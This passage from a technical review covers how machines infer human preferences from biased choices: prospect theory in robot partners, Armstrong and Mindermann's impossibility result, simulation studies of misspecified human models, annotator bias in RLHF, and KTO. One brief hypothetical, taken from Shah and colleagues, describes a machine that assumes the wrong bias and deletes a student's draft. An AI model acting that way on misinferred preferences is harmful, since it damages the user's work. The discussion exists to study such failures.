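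| A robot can adapt to a new partner's attitude to risk | Simulation |
| Assuming CPT helps a robot learn what its users want | Simulation |

None of the human studies compared CPT with a noisy-rational model that allows curved utility. A decisive study would need choices for which the two models make different predictions, and small changes to the cup task would provide them. Suppose the stable tower always stands and earns 20 points, while the unstable one stands 80% of the time and earns 30. With the 1992 parameters, CPT gives the stable tower a value of 14.0 and the unstable one 12.1. If the cups were on a shaky table, where the stable tower stands 25% of the time and the unstable one 20%, the values would be 4.1 and 5.2, so CPT predicts that people would switch to the unstable tower. The noisy-rational model cannot produce both preferences with any utility function for points.

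Each person should make both choices many times for real money, because repetition separates a stable preference from random error. Half the participants should read the odds, and the other half should learn them by building towers. The researchers should fit every model to some of the choices and score it on the rest. The statistical test should count each person as one observation.

The study should then put the models in a robot and add a third robot that predicts that its partner will make whichever choice they have made most often so far. It would need about 50 participants, rather than ten, for a 90% chance of detecting an effect on completion time half as large as the one Kwon and colleagues measured. The difference between the risk-aware robot and the one that only counts past choices is probably smaller, so detecting it would take even more people. That comparison is also more useful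 to an engineer, because counting past choices requires no theory of risk.

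## Working out what people want from biased choices

Reward inference is the attempt to work out from a person's behaviour what they were trying to achieve. A machine needs this information to choose what to do for that person in a new situation, although counting their past choices may be enough to predict the next one in the same task.

The invented driver from earlier pays $35 to stop at a yellow light rather than risk a 5% chance of a $500 ticket. This driver may overweight the 5% chance, or a ticket may be bad enough for them to justify stopping. If they overweight the chance, a car driving for them would save them $10 on average by accelerating, but if a ticket is that bad for them, accelerating would make them worse off.

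*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A machine that allows only for random error cannot determine whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. If it assumes the wrong bias, such as too strong a preference for immediate rewards, it might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night and then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

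### Every reward fits

A policy is a complete description of what a person does in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split the policy π into a reward function R and a decision rule D, which turns rewards into actions and contains all of the person's biases. The machine has to find a pair that satisfies

D(R) = π

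Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer cannot help. Even then, every possible reward function fits, because there is always a decision rule that ignores the reward and produces π. These are some of the pairs that fit a driver who stops:

| Decision rule | Reward | What it implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Follow π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing, and stops anyway |
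| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | Wants to stop for its own sake |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | Hates stopping, and always does what they hate |
| The true rule, with the sign of the reward flipped first | The true reward times −1 | Wants to lose money, and is bad at it |

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with rival scientific theories. If two theories make identical predictions, no data can distinguish them, but a scientist can use either one. A machine that acts for somebody can't treat two accounts of that person as interchangeable just because they predict the same behaviour, since they may call for opposite kinds of help. Whatever the machine does, its policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under at least one reward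 function.

When too many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a program produces a pair that fits, one more line can apply D to R to get π, and a few more can turn π into any of the first three pairs in the table. Those three are therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Adding two minus signs reverses the true pair, and adding them again restores it, so neither version can be much simpler than the other.

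These results hold for any programming language in which such steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is more complex than the first three. A full account of someone's biases would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways their offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. People also disagree about whether some choices are biased, including the usual answers to the Allais paradox. If this argument is right, a preference for simplicity leads the machine to an absurd answer, and even if it is wrong, the machine still cannot tell the true reward from its opposite.

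Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Requiring the reward and the decision rule to be about equally complex would exclude the first three pairs, but it would still allow mixtures in which the driver wants nothing in some situations and wants exactly what they do in the others.

### What people assume about each other

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a related proposal from psychology, in which people understand others by assuming that they act rationally and reasoning backwards from their actions to their goals. A machine would also need such assumptions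 to infer what people want.

It might also help to know how a person reached a decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a full house at poker, and only one hand Bob could hold would beat it. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. If Alice were a computer program, anyone could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, as long as its labels meant what they seemed to mean. Nobody knows how to read the corresponding labels in a human brain.

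Most researchers make the stronger and simpler assumption that they know the form of the person's decision rule. The practical question is then how much a wrong assumption distorts their estimate of what the person wants.

### When inference is worse than none

To answer it, Chan and colleagues used simulated people whose biases came from altered Bellman equations. This let them compare the inferred rewards with the true ones, which nobody can do with certainty for real people. Each of their 20 random environments had ten states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which made 64 possible reward functions. The machine observed 3, 15 or 30 actions and updated the probability of each reward function by Bayes' rule. It did this exactly, so errors could come only from the human model or from ambiguous behaviour. The score was the log loss:

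−ln P(true reward | behaviour)

Lower is better. If all 64 reward functions are equally likely at first, a machine that learns nothing scores ln 64 ≈ 4.16.

Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as noisy-rational could give a worse score than skipping inference altogether. This can happen with the yellow-light driver. Suppose the machine starts with a 50% probability that a ticket is as bad for the driver as losing $500, and a 50% probability that it is as bad as losing $1,000. The true value is $500, and the driver follows the risk-aware model, so they stop about seven times in ten. A noisy-rational model with β = 0.1 per dollar predicts that the driver stops 27% of the time if the ticket counts as $500 and 82% if it counts as $1,000. The probability the machine assigns to the true value falls to 2.6% after seven stops at ten lights and to 0.07% after fourteen stops at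 twenty, so more data makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

With the risk-aware model, the same ten lights would lead to the correct answer. A driver who overweighted the chance of a $1,000 loss would accelerate only 0.3% of the time, so three accelerations in ten practically rule out that reward.

Chan and colleagues set β to 10 in their noisy-rational model, and some of the harm may come from assuming that people are so reliable. In the driver example, with β lowered from 0.1 to 0.01, the machine assigns the truth a probability of 38% after ten lights. This is still worse than the 50% it started with, but it assigns much less probability to the wrong answer than it did with the higher β. An engineer who suspects a bias but cannot model it can limit the damage by assuming a low β.

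Even a rough model of the bias can improve on the noisy-rational model. In many cases the machine did better with a model that had the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It even did better with a model that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short horizon.

### How a bias can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that, with 30 observed actions, a machine that knew a person's bias exactly could learn more about what that person wanted than it could from a rational person. This was true for at least one setting of every bias except one. They had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

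Rational people with different wants often do the same thing. Suppose one action is worth θ points, where θ is 1, 2 or 3, and the other is worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, so their behaviour reveals nothing about θ. A noisy-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2 and 95% if θ is 3. A machine that knows β can therefore work out θ if it observes enough of this person's choices.

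A simulated driving test showed the same effect. A driver wanted to merge between two slower cars, and the machine had to work out which of four weights the driver put on speed. Learning the exact weight would give it ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, and the machine gained only 0.004 nats. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The machine gained 0.70 nats from the three-step driver, about what it would gain by splitting the four weights into two pairs. It gained 0.56 nats from the five-step driver, about what it would gain by separating one weight from the other three.

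A second method, which searches for a single best estimate of the reward, also did better with the short-sighted drivers. But the researchers started the search from the true reward, an advantage no real machine would have.

Chan and colleagues compared each bias at its best setting, and many other settings made inference worse, so their results don't show that real biases usually help. Few people are likely to resemble the two most informative settings. The first was optimism with ω = 3.16, which multiplies the odds of a result by about 24 for every extra point it is worth. The second was "illusion of control" with n = 0.1, which makes a person treat all possible results as almost equally likely, the opposite of the illusion.

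The exception was the version based on prospect theory, which never beat rational behaviour. It replaced each reward r with

ln(1 + r) for gains

−c · ln(1 + |r|) for losses

where c sets the degree of loss aversion. It left the probabilities alone. Such a person plans perfectly for slightly different rewards, which may be why their behaviour was no more revealing than a rational person's. The experiment did not include probability weighting, so it doesn't show whether a person who follows CPT would be easier or harder to learn from.

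Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This would work only if people could keep to a known planning horizon, and the study used only simulated people.

### How accurate the human model must be

Nobody will ever have a perfect human model, so Hong and colleagues asked whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They considered a machine that picks whichever reward parameters θ make the observed actions most probable. They also assumed that, with the right human model, the data would determine a single θ, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

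Their first theorem is discouraging. If people choose from a continuous range of actions, then for any data and any assumed model there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the model, but for whom the inferred parameters are wrong by at least half of the possible range. (The theorem as printed promises a slightly larger error, which is impossible when the inferred value is in the middle of the range.)

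In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers pay more if θ is near 1, and low numbers pay more if it is near 0. The person picks 1, so a machine that models people as noisily rational infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose real people match the model except that, when θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than it predicts to pick a number within a tiny distance of 1. The person's choice is then much better evidence for a θ near 0, even though the KL divergence between the person and the model is negligible if that distance is small enough.

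This person is biased at exactly the point where the data happen to lie, and nowhere else. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice. They exclude it with a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires a constant c > 0 such that, for every state, action and pair of reward parameters,

ln P(a | θ′) ≤ ln P(a | θ) + slope · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2) · (θ′ − θ)²

The slope is the slope of ln P(a | θ) at θ. The graph of an action's log-probability against θ must bend downwards everywhere, by at least a fixed amount. An action that becomes less likely as θ rises can therefore never become more likely again as θ rises further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not make them switch to vanilla.

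If both the real person and the assumed model meet this condition, the second theorem limits the average error:

Average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) · KL

Here KL is the divergence between the person and the model at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving it halves the upper bound on the squared error.

For the driver at the yellow light, let θ be the amount of money that a ticket feels like losing. Its true value is $500, and the machine considers values from $500 to $900. Over this range, the noisy-rational model with β = 0.1 has a c of about 0.0000049. (With unlimited data, only the assumed model has to meet the condition.) The model's divergence from the risk-aware driver is 0.39 nats, so the error can be at most about $400. The machine would infer a θ of about $860, an error of $360. This is within the theorem's limit, but the limit is of little use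 here because the model is so far from the driver's behavior.

The limit also becomes weaker as people become more consistent. For a choice between two actions, c is proportional to P(1 − P), which is close to zero when one action is almost certain.

Hong and colleagues also derive upper limits on the divergence for particular biases, but these are too loose to use as estimates. For the van driver with a discount factor of 0.9, mistaking a 20% risk of a breakdown for 19.5% gives a limit of 20 nats, whereas even the coin-toss prediction for a 75% majority was off by only 0.13 nats.

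The condition can fail even without an unlikely coincidence. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. As θ rises, the move therefore becomes less likely and then more likely again. However, when they simulated false beliefs and short-sightedness in other grids, small divergences led to small errors.

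The researchers also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The machine had to infer where the pad was, which the researchers already knew. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one program to imitate all ten players. They then gave the machine models of human play that mixed this program with a near-optimal player in different proportions. The closer the model was to the imitation program, the more accurately the machine inferred the pad's position.

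This is encouraging, but the test used the imitation program in place of the ten people, and every model in the series moved straight towards that program. In practice, researchers who improve a human model might fix one bias and leave another. The two errors may have been cancelling out, in which case fixing only one could make the results worse.

A model of a person can also be wrong about which options that person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in a flashy packet. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations, some of these mistakes cancelled out on average. The worst occurred when only the robot knew about the best option, and in the extreme case the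 robot concluded the opposite of the truth.

### Errors that do no harm

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which departures from each standard model cause no error given unlimited data, rather than how large the error could be. They judged error by two standards. The weaker requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

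| Assumed model | Finds the best policies if the person | Ranks all policies correctly if the person |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Behaves exactly as assumed | Never |
| Noisy-rational | Is always most likely to take the best action | Is noisy-rational, with any β |
| Reward plus a bonus for randomness | Meets a condition with no simple description | Fits the model, with any weight on the bonus |

The noisy-rational model is thus much safer than the optimal one. Its condition in the middle column also shows which biases matter. When accelerating is best, overweighting small risks harms this kind of inference only if it makes the driver more likely to stop than to accelerate. These are the same cases in which the noisy-rational model cannot predict the majority's choice.

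None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. For example, if the van driver's discount factor is ρ = 0.9, driving fast is worthwhile only if it earns more than about 5.3 points a day, but a driver with ρ = 0.7 drives fast for 5. A machine that assumes 0.9 will infer that a fast day is worth more than about 5.3 points to this driver. If it then plans for the driver using 0.9, it will drive fast, although careful driving would bring more at the true value of 5 points. This sensitivity to the discount factor surprised Skalse and Abate because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

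Under their strict standard, even a tiny difference in the best policies counts as a failure. They expect a slightly wrong discount factor to give a roughly correct answer, which is compatible with Hong and colleagues' limits.

Skalse and Abate also show that none of these models can guarantee the right behaviour in a new environment with different transition probabilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that observing people in sufficiently different environments can give this guarantee, even if the reward remains partly unknown. But observing people in more environments does not remove the ambiguity between wants and biases, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the machine has been given what the person does in every state.

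### Learning the bias from data

A machine could try to learn a person's decision rule from data instead of assuming a particular bias. Shah and colleagues tested this idea with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers apply an approximate version of the Bellman equation. Training can adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour. The machine can then keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards until they explain that behaviour.

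To avoid the impossibility result, the researchers assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. Each of their two methods added another assumption. In the first, they assumed that the machine knows the person's true rewards in some tasks, so it can learn the decision rule from those and apply it to the rest. In the second, they assumed that the person is close to optimal, so the machine trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

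The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. There were twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator: an optimal one, five with a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a version of each with random error added. The machine inferred the rewards and planned with them. These averages show how much of the maximum possible reward it obtained:

| Method | No random error | With random error | All twelve |
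|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learns the rule, person assumed close to optimal | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Assumes a noisy-rational person | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Assumes an optimal person | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Ignores the bias, but plans exactly | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the rule had the best overall averages, mostly because it worked both for people who made random errors and for people who did not. For people who made no random errors, it did no better than assuming they were optimal. An exact planner that ignored their biases did about nine points better than either method, because the neural network's approximations reduced performance more than ignoring the biases did. Learning a bias helped most clearly with hyperbolic discounters who also made random errors. The machine obtained almost 99% of the maximum when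 it was told some of their rewards, compared with about 76% when it assumed they were noisy-rational.

The task was also forgiving. Shah and colleagues point out that a machine can do well in these grids by finding the square with the best reward, which most biased demonstrators eventually reach.

One variant illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. When the machine learned the rule and the rewards together without first training the network on optimal behaviour, it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from optimal behaviour. Yet planning with the rewards inferred by the better predictor obtained only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Accurate predictions therefore do not show that a machine has inferred what a person wants.

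Real people may not meet the shared assumption. A person's caution can depend on whether they read the odds or learned them from experience, so a rule inferred from their choices in one task may be wrong for another. People also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning from biased people assume that people's behaviour stays fixed. The paper instead infers rewards from someone who is still learning.

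### Learning from risky comparisons

Robots can also learn from comparisons, by asking a person which of two actions they prefer. When a robot moves among pedestrians, its actions have uncertain results, so the answers depend on both what the person wants and how they weigh risks. Tung and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether the robot should model both.

The simulated robot could choose among seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, in corridors, doorways and other spaces. For each action, a pedestrian simulator produced 50 possible results. Five features described each result: the robot's progress, the smoothness of its path, its distance from people, how far they had to move aside, and the number of collisions. The simulated users compared pairs of actions, and some of their answers were random errors.

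One kind of user followed expected utility. Two others followed CPT, one with the median parameters from 1992 and one with stronger biases (λ = 3, α = 0.8 and both weighting parameters at 0.5). One learner assumed expected utility and estimated only the weights of the five features, while the other assumed CPT and also estimated its parameters. The researchers then measured regret, which is how much value the user lost when the robot chose an action in a new scene.

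Each learner had lower regret than the other when its model matched the user. With CPT users, the CPT learner kept improving as it saw more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner wrongly treats the user's attitude to risk as a difference in what they value, as happened with the yellow-light driver and the $1,000 ticket. With expected-utility users, the CPT learner did worse because it had more parameters to estimate from the same data.

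The CPT learner could separate what users wanted from their biases because the form of the bias was built into it, and the simulated users' biases had exactly that form. The expected-utility learner could not represent curved utility, so the comparison does not show whether a model of ordinary risk aversion would have worked as well.

The simulation also misrepresented the rarest dangers. Each action had only 50 results, so any result that appeared had a probability of at least 2%. A collision with a one-in-a-thousand chance would be missing from the results of 95% of actions and would appear at least 20 times too likely in the rest. In the upcoming tests with people, the researchers will not know participants' true weights, but they could pay participants according to weights set in advance and check whether the robot recovers them.

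## Biased judgements in the training of language models

Language models also learn from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every response a score r. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The reward model usually rests on the noisy-rational formula for two options:

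P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(1) − r(2)]))

The formula uses the same fixed β, often 1, for every annotator and every question, so a bias that most annotators share pushes the scores in the wrong direction. Suppose three out of four annotators prefer the wrong answer. Whatever fixed β the developers choose, the formula fits the annotators' choices best when the wrong answer scores higher. The gap is ln 3 / β, which is 1.1 points if β is 1 and 11 points if β is 0.1.

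### A separate β for each judgement

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β differ from one judgement to the next. A second language model, the judge, reads the question, the two answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The reward model then uses

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (c − D)))

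Here c is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of the two experiments, c was 0.40 and k was 30, so β was 0.95 for a judgement with D = 0.3 and 0.05 for one with D = 0.5. In practice, suspicious judgements therefore have almost no effect.

The estimate of β depends on both the question and the annotator's answer. In a famous problem, people read that Linda is bright, outspoken and concerned with social justice. Most think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist activist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. An annotator who avoids this mistake has given a valuable judgement, and distrusting every answer to the question would lose it. When the researchers tried a β that depended only on the question, the trained model did no better than with a fixed β.

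The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions written to provoke biases. One has 205 questions on 8 biases. The other has 30,000 cases on 30 biases, but they left out those on stereotyping. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, then simulated annotators by labelling the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one.

On the larger set, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training. Afterwards, its accuracy depended on the share of biased labels and on how the researchers set β:

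| Biased labels for each correct label | Fixed β | Separate β for each judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On the smaller set, accuracy at three to one was 49.2%, compared with about 10% for a fixed β, but guessing at random between two answers would score about 50%. The 8.3-point gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant, since the test had only 21 questions.

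The fixed-β models were bound to fail because three quarters of their labels were wrong. Using a separate β can give the correct label more weight than the biased ones combined. When a question has one correct label and three biased ones, the biased labels are all for the same answer, so they have the same β. The correct answer gets the higher score if its β is more than three times theirs, and it does so easily if the judge can tell which answer is biased.

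The results depend heavily on the judge. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but hardly changed for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong. They compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with a reward model trained on the judge's output alone, so it is unclear how much the simulated human labels contributed.

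### What a lower β throws away

A judgement with a β of 0 has no effect on the scores. This method keeps β between 0 and 1, so it can ignore a judgement but cannot count it as evidence for the other answer, which a correct model of the bias could do.

Suppose annotators follow the noisy-rational model with β = 1, except that a bias makes answer B look 2 points better than it is. If answer A is really 0.9 points better, 75% of annotators choose B. A model that includes this bias can recover the true difference from their choices. A 75% share implies that B appears ln 3 ≈ 1.1 points better, and subtracting the 2-point bias leaves A ahead by 0.9. The biased choices are useful evidence here because 88% of annotators would have chosen B if the two answers were equally good.

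Suppose B is better by 1 point, so that 95% choose it. The same subtraction gives the right result. But if the judge flags every choice of B as biased and β drops to 0, only the 5% who chose A still count, and the reward model scores A above B. This could not happen in the experiment, where the biased answer was always wrong. Real annotators often compare responses to prompts that have no correct answer, and a response that appeals to a bias can still be the better one.

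Lowering β therefore discards information, and Chan and colleagues showed in simulations that a correctly modelled bias can be more informative than rational behaviour. But correcting for a bias requires an accurate estimate of its size. If the bias were worth 0.5 points, a machine that subtracted 2 would also wrongly prefer A in the second case. Nobody has measured the size of such biases in the people who label language model responses, so a lower β is a reasonable choice when the judge is good at spotting the bias and its size is unknown.

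### How reliable real annotators are

Annotators' choices may be less firm than the formula assumes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected. Many of them can't have had a strong reason for their first choice, though this doesn't show that the choice was wrong.

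Wu also trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 30% of the labels did much more damage when they came from the closest comparisons than from the clearest ones. The average error rate therefore matters less than where the errors fall, which supports the idea of a separate β.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two existing sets of human ratings and found that inconsistency skewed them in a particular direction. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show which verdicts were right, because consistent annotators can share a bias. Annotators can also pass a consistency check while disagreeing with each other, for example if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally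 supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving less weight to answers with no real opinion behind them, but keeping disagreements that reflect different values. A single number such as β can't represent that distinction unless something else first identifies which case applies.

### Judging a system by what it might do next

Annotators can also depart from the usual formula for sensible reasons. An annotator might compare two video clips of a self-driving car, one where it takes a short road along a cliff and one where it takes a long detour. Both clips end safely. The cliff road might be worth 10 points if the car gets through and −100 if it falls, while the detour is worth 4. The cliff road is then better only if the chance of a fall is below about 5.5%, so the right choice depends on how well the car will drive after training. If the reward model counts only what happened in the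 clips, it will treat a preference for the detour as a dislike of short roads.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, keep the noisy-rational formula but replace the rewards in each clip with the advantages of the actions:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The values of the action, Q(s, a), and of the state, V(s), both depend on how the annotator expects the agent to behave afterwards. An earlier version of this approach assumed that annotators expect perfect behaviour. Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should instead have in mind the best behaviour that training on their answers could produce.

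If a wrong belief makes an annotator misjudge the value of one action by ε, the trained agent provably loses at most ε / (1 − ρ) in expected return, where ρ is the discount factor. With ρ = 0.9, a one-point misjudgement can reduce expected return by up to 10 points. The proof assumes noiseless comparisons of single steps and an agent that stores a separate choice for every state, so it does not cover language models.

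In a simulation on a seven-by-seven grid with two cliff squares, the agent made random moves at a rate it could not reduce. The simulated annotator assumed a rate that could be wrong. These are the average returns after training:

| Rate the annotator assumed | Real rate 0% | Real rate 10% | Real rate 30% | Real rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
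| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief was best in three of the four columns. But at a real rate of 10%, an annotator who assumed perfect play produced about twice the return of one who assumed the correct rate. A belief closer to the truth isn't always better either. For the clumsiest agent, assuming 10% was worse than assuming 0%.

The researchers then tested whether real people's beliefs affect their answers. They recruited 259 people and divided them into three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one faster and one more cautious clip in each pair. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks and made the groups equal in size, 46 people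 remained in each.

People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would prefer more cautious driving about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis included only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The videos may have changed how confident people felt, so this filter could have created or hidden part of the difference.

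It is reasonable to prefer caution after seeing a car crash, and a lower β would only discard the answers that reflect this caution. A better remedy is to show annotators typical examples of the system's current behavior, as Dandekar and colleagues suggest, and to include its failures. Nobody has yet shown that this produces a better system in a full training run with human labels.

People may also judge a language model's half-finished solution to a maths problem by where they expect it to lead. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, built a training method on this assumption, and it mostly beat a standard method. But the method learned from maths comparisons based on whether the final answers were correct, so the improvement is not evidence about how people judge.

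### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

The best-known use of prospect theory in language model training dates from 2024. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response instead of a comparison. It measures how much more likely the model has become to write response y to prompt x than a fixed reference model:

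r = ln [ P_model(y | x) / P_reference(y | x) ]

The reference point z is the average of r over the responses the model now writes. Each response then has a value:

v = λ_D · logistic(k · (r − z)) if the label is "good"

v = λ_U · logistic(k · (z − r)) if the label is "bad"

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and k sets the steepness. The loss is the average of λ − v, with the λ that matches the label. Training reduces it by making good responses more likely than the reference point and bad ones less likely.

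The formula keeps the reference point and diminishing sensitivity to both gains and losses. It replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power curve with the logistic function, which is easier to optimise. It also leaves out probability weighting, on the grounds that people never see the full range of responses a model might give. Loss aversion is optional, and λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default. The recommended settings give good examples as much total weight as bad ones, or up to 50% more.

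Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, at sizes from 1 to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, they could discard up to 90% of the good examples and still do better than DPO. They also changed parts of the formula and tested the resulting models on school maths and a set of hard reasoning tasks:

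| Version | School maths | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| Standard KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| No reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| Straight line instead of a curve | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| Bad examples count twice as much as good ones | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| Good examples count twice as much as bad ones | 43.0% | 45.3% |

The fifth version is the closest to the loss aversion that psychologists measure, and it did much worse than the standard one. The curve clearly matters, but one explanation for this has nothing to do with psychology. With k = 0.1, a response whose r is 48 above the reference point has only about a thirtieth of the influence of one at the reference point. Extreme cases, many of which may be mislabelled, therefore have little effect on training.

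KTO uses the shape of a human value function, but it doesn't predict what any person will choose. Kwon and colleagues' risk-aware model gives a probability that a driver will stop, which researchers can test against a survey of drivers, but KTO gives no probability that an annotator will call a response good. Its gains and losses are changes in the model's probabilities, which annotators never see. A high score in maths therefore shows that the formula trains models well, but it doesn't show that people value text as the formula describes. Ethayarajh and colleagues wrote that the value function for money gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

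KTO is still used as a training method. In Kim and colleagues' 2026 tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, it won 63.9% of comparisons on a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 60.1% for their own method and 44.5% for DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, especially when one label is much more common or the labels are noisy. These practical advantages don't depend on prospect theory being true. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that KTO can work well but points out that training does not exactly minimise the stated loss, because it treats the reference point as fixed at each step.

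Two of KTO's creators later restored probability weighting in *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025). Methods that keep collecting fresh responses from the model usually outperform those that use a fixed set, as KTO and DPO normally do. Liu et al. suggest that fresh responses better match people's impression of what the model can produce. Their modified methods update the reference model during training and limit how far each word's probability can move from its probability under that model, a limit derived from the weighting function. On a fixed set of suitable responses, these methods did as well as training on fresh ones.

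Most of the gain came from updating the reference model, but matching the results for fresh responses also required the limit. Liu and colleagues assumed that people distort the probabilities of words as they do those of money gambles, because measuring the distortion directly would be infeasible. Their approach also worked on maths problems, where a program checks the answers and no human perception is involved.

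## Predicting choices from data instead of theory

A machine that only has to predict a choice may not need to identify the bias behind it. The robot that helped people stack cups could have guessed the right tower by counting how often earlier people had built each one. But counting only works if other people have faced the same choice, while a theory can be used to predict new ones. We can therefore measure a theory's worth by how many people a machine would have to watch before their average behaviour predicted the next person's choice as well as the theory does.

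In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) used this measure, the equivalent number of observations, to score an open competition called CPC18. Teams received people's choices in 210 problems and had to predict how often people would choose each option in 60 new problems. The problems included versions of the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, and people chose repeatedly, at first without feedback and then with it. Forty-six teams registered, and 20 submitted a model.

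| Entry | Rank | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural theory combined with machine learning | 1 | 23.7 |
| Behavioural theory alone | 2 | 22.7 |
| Machine learning without any behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

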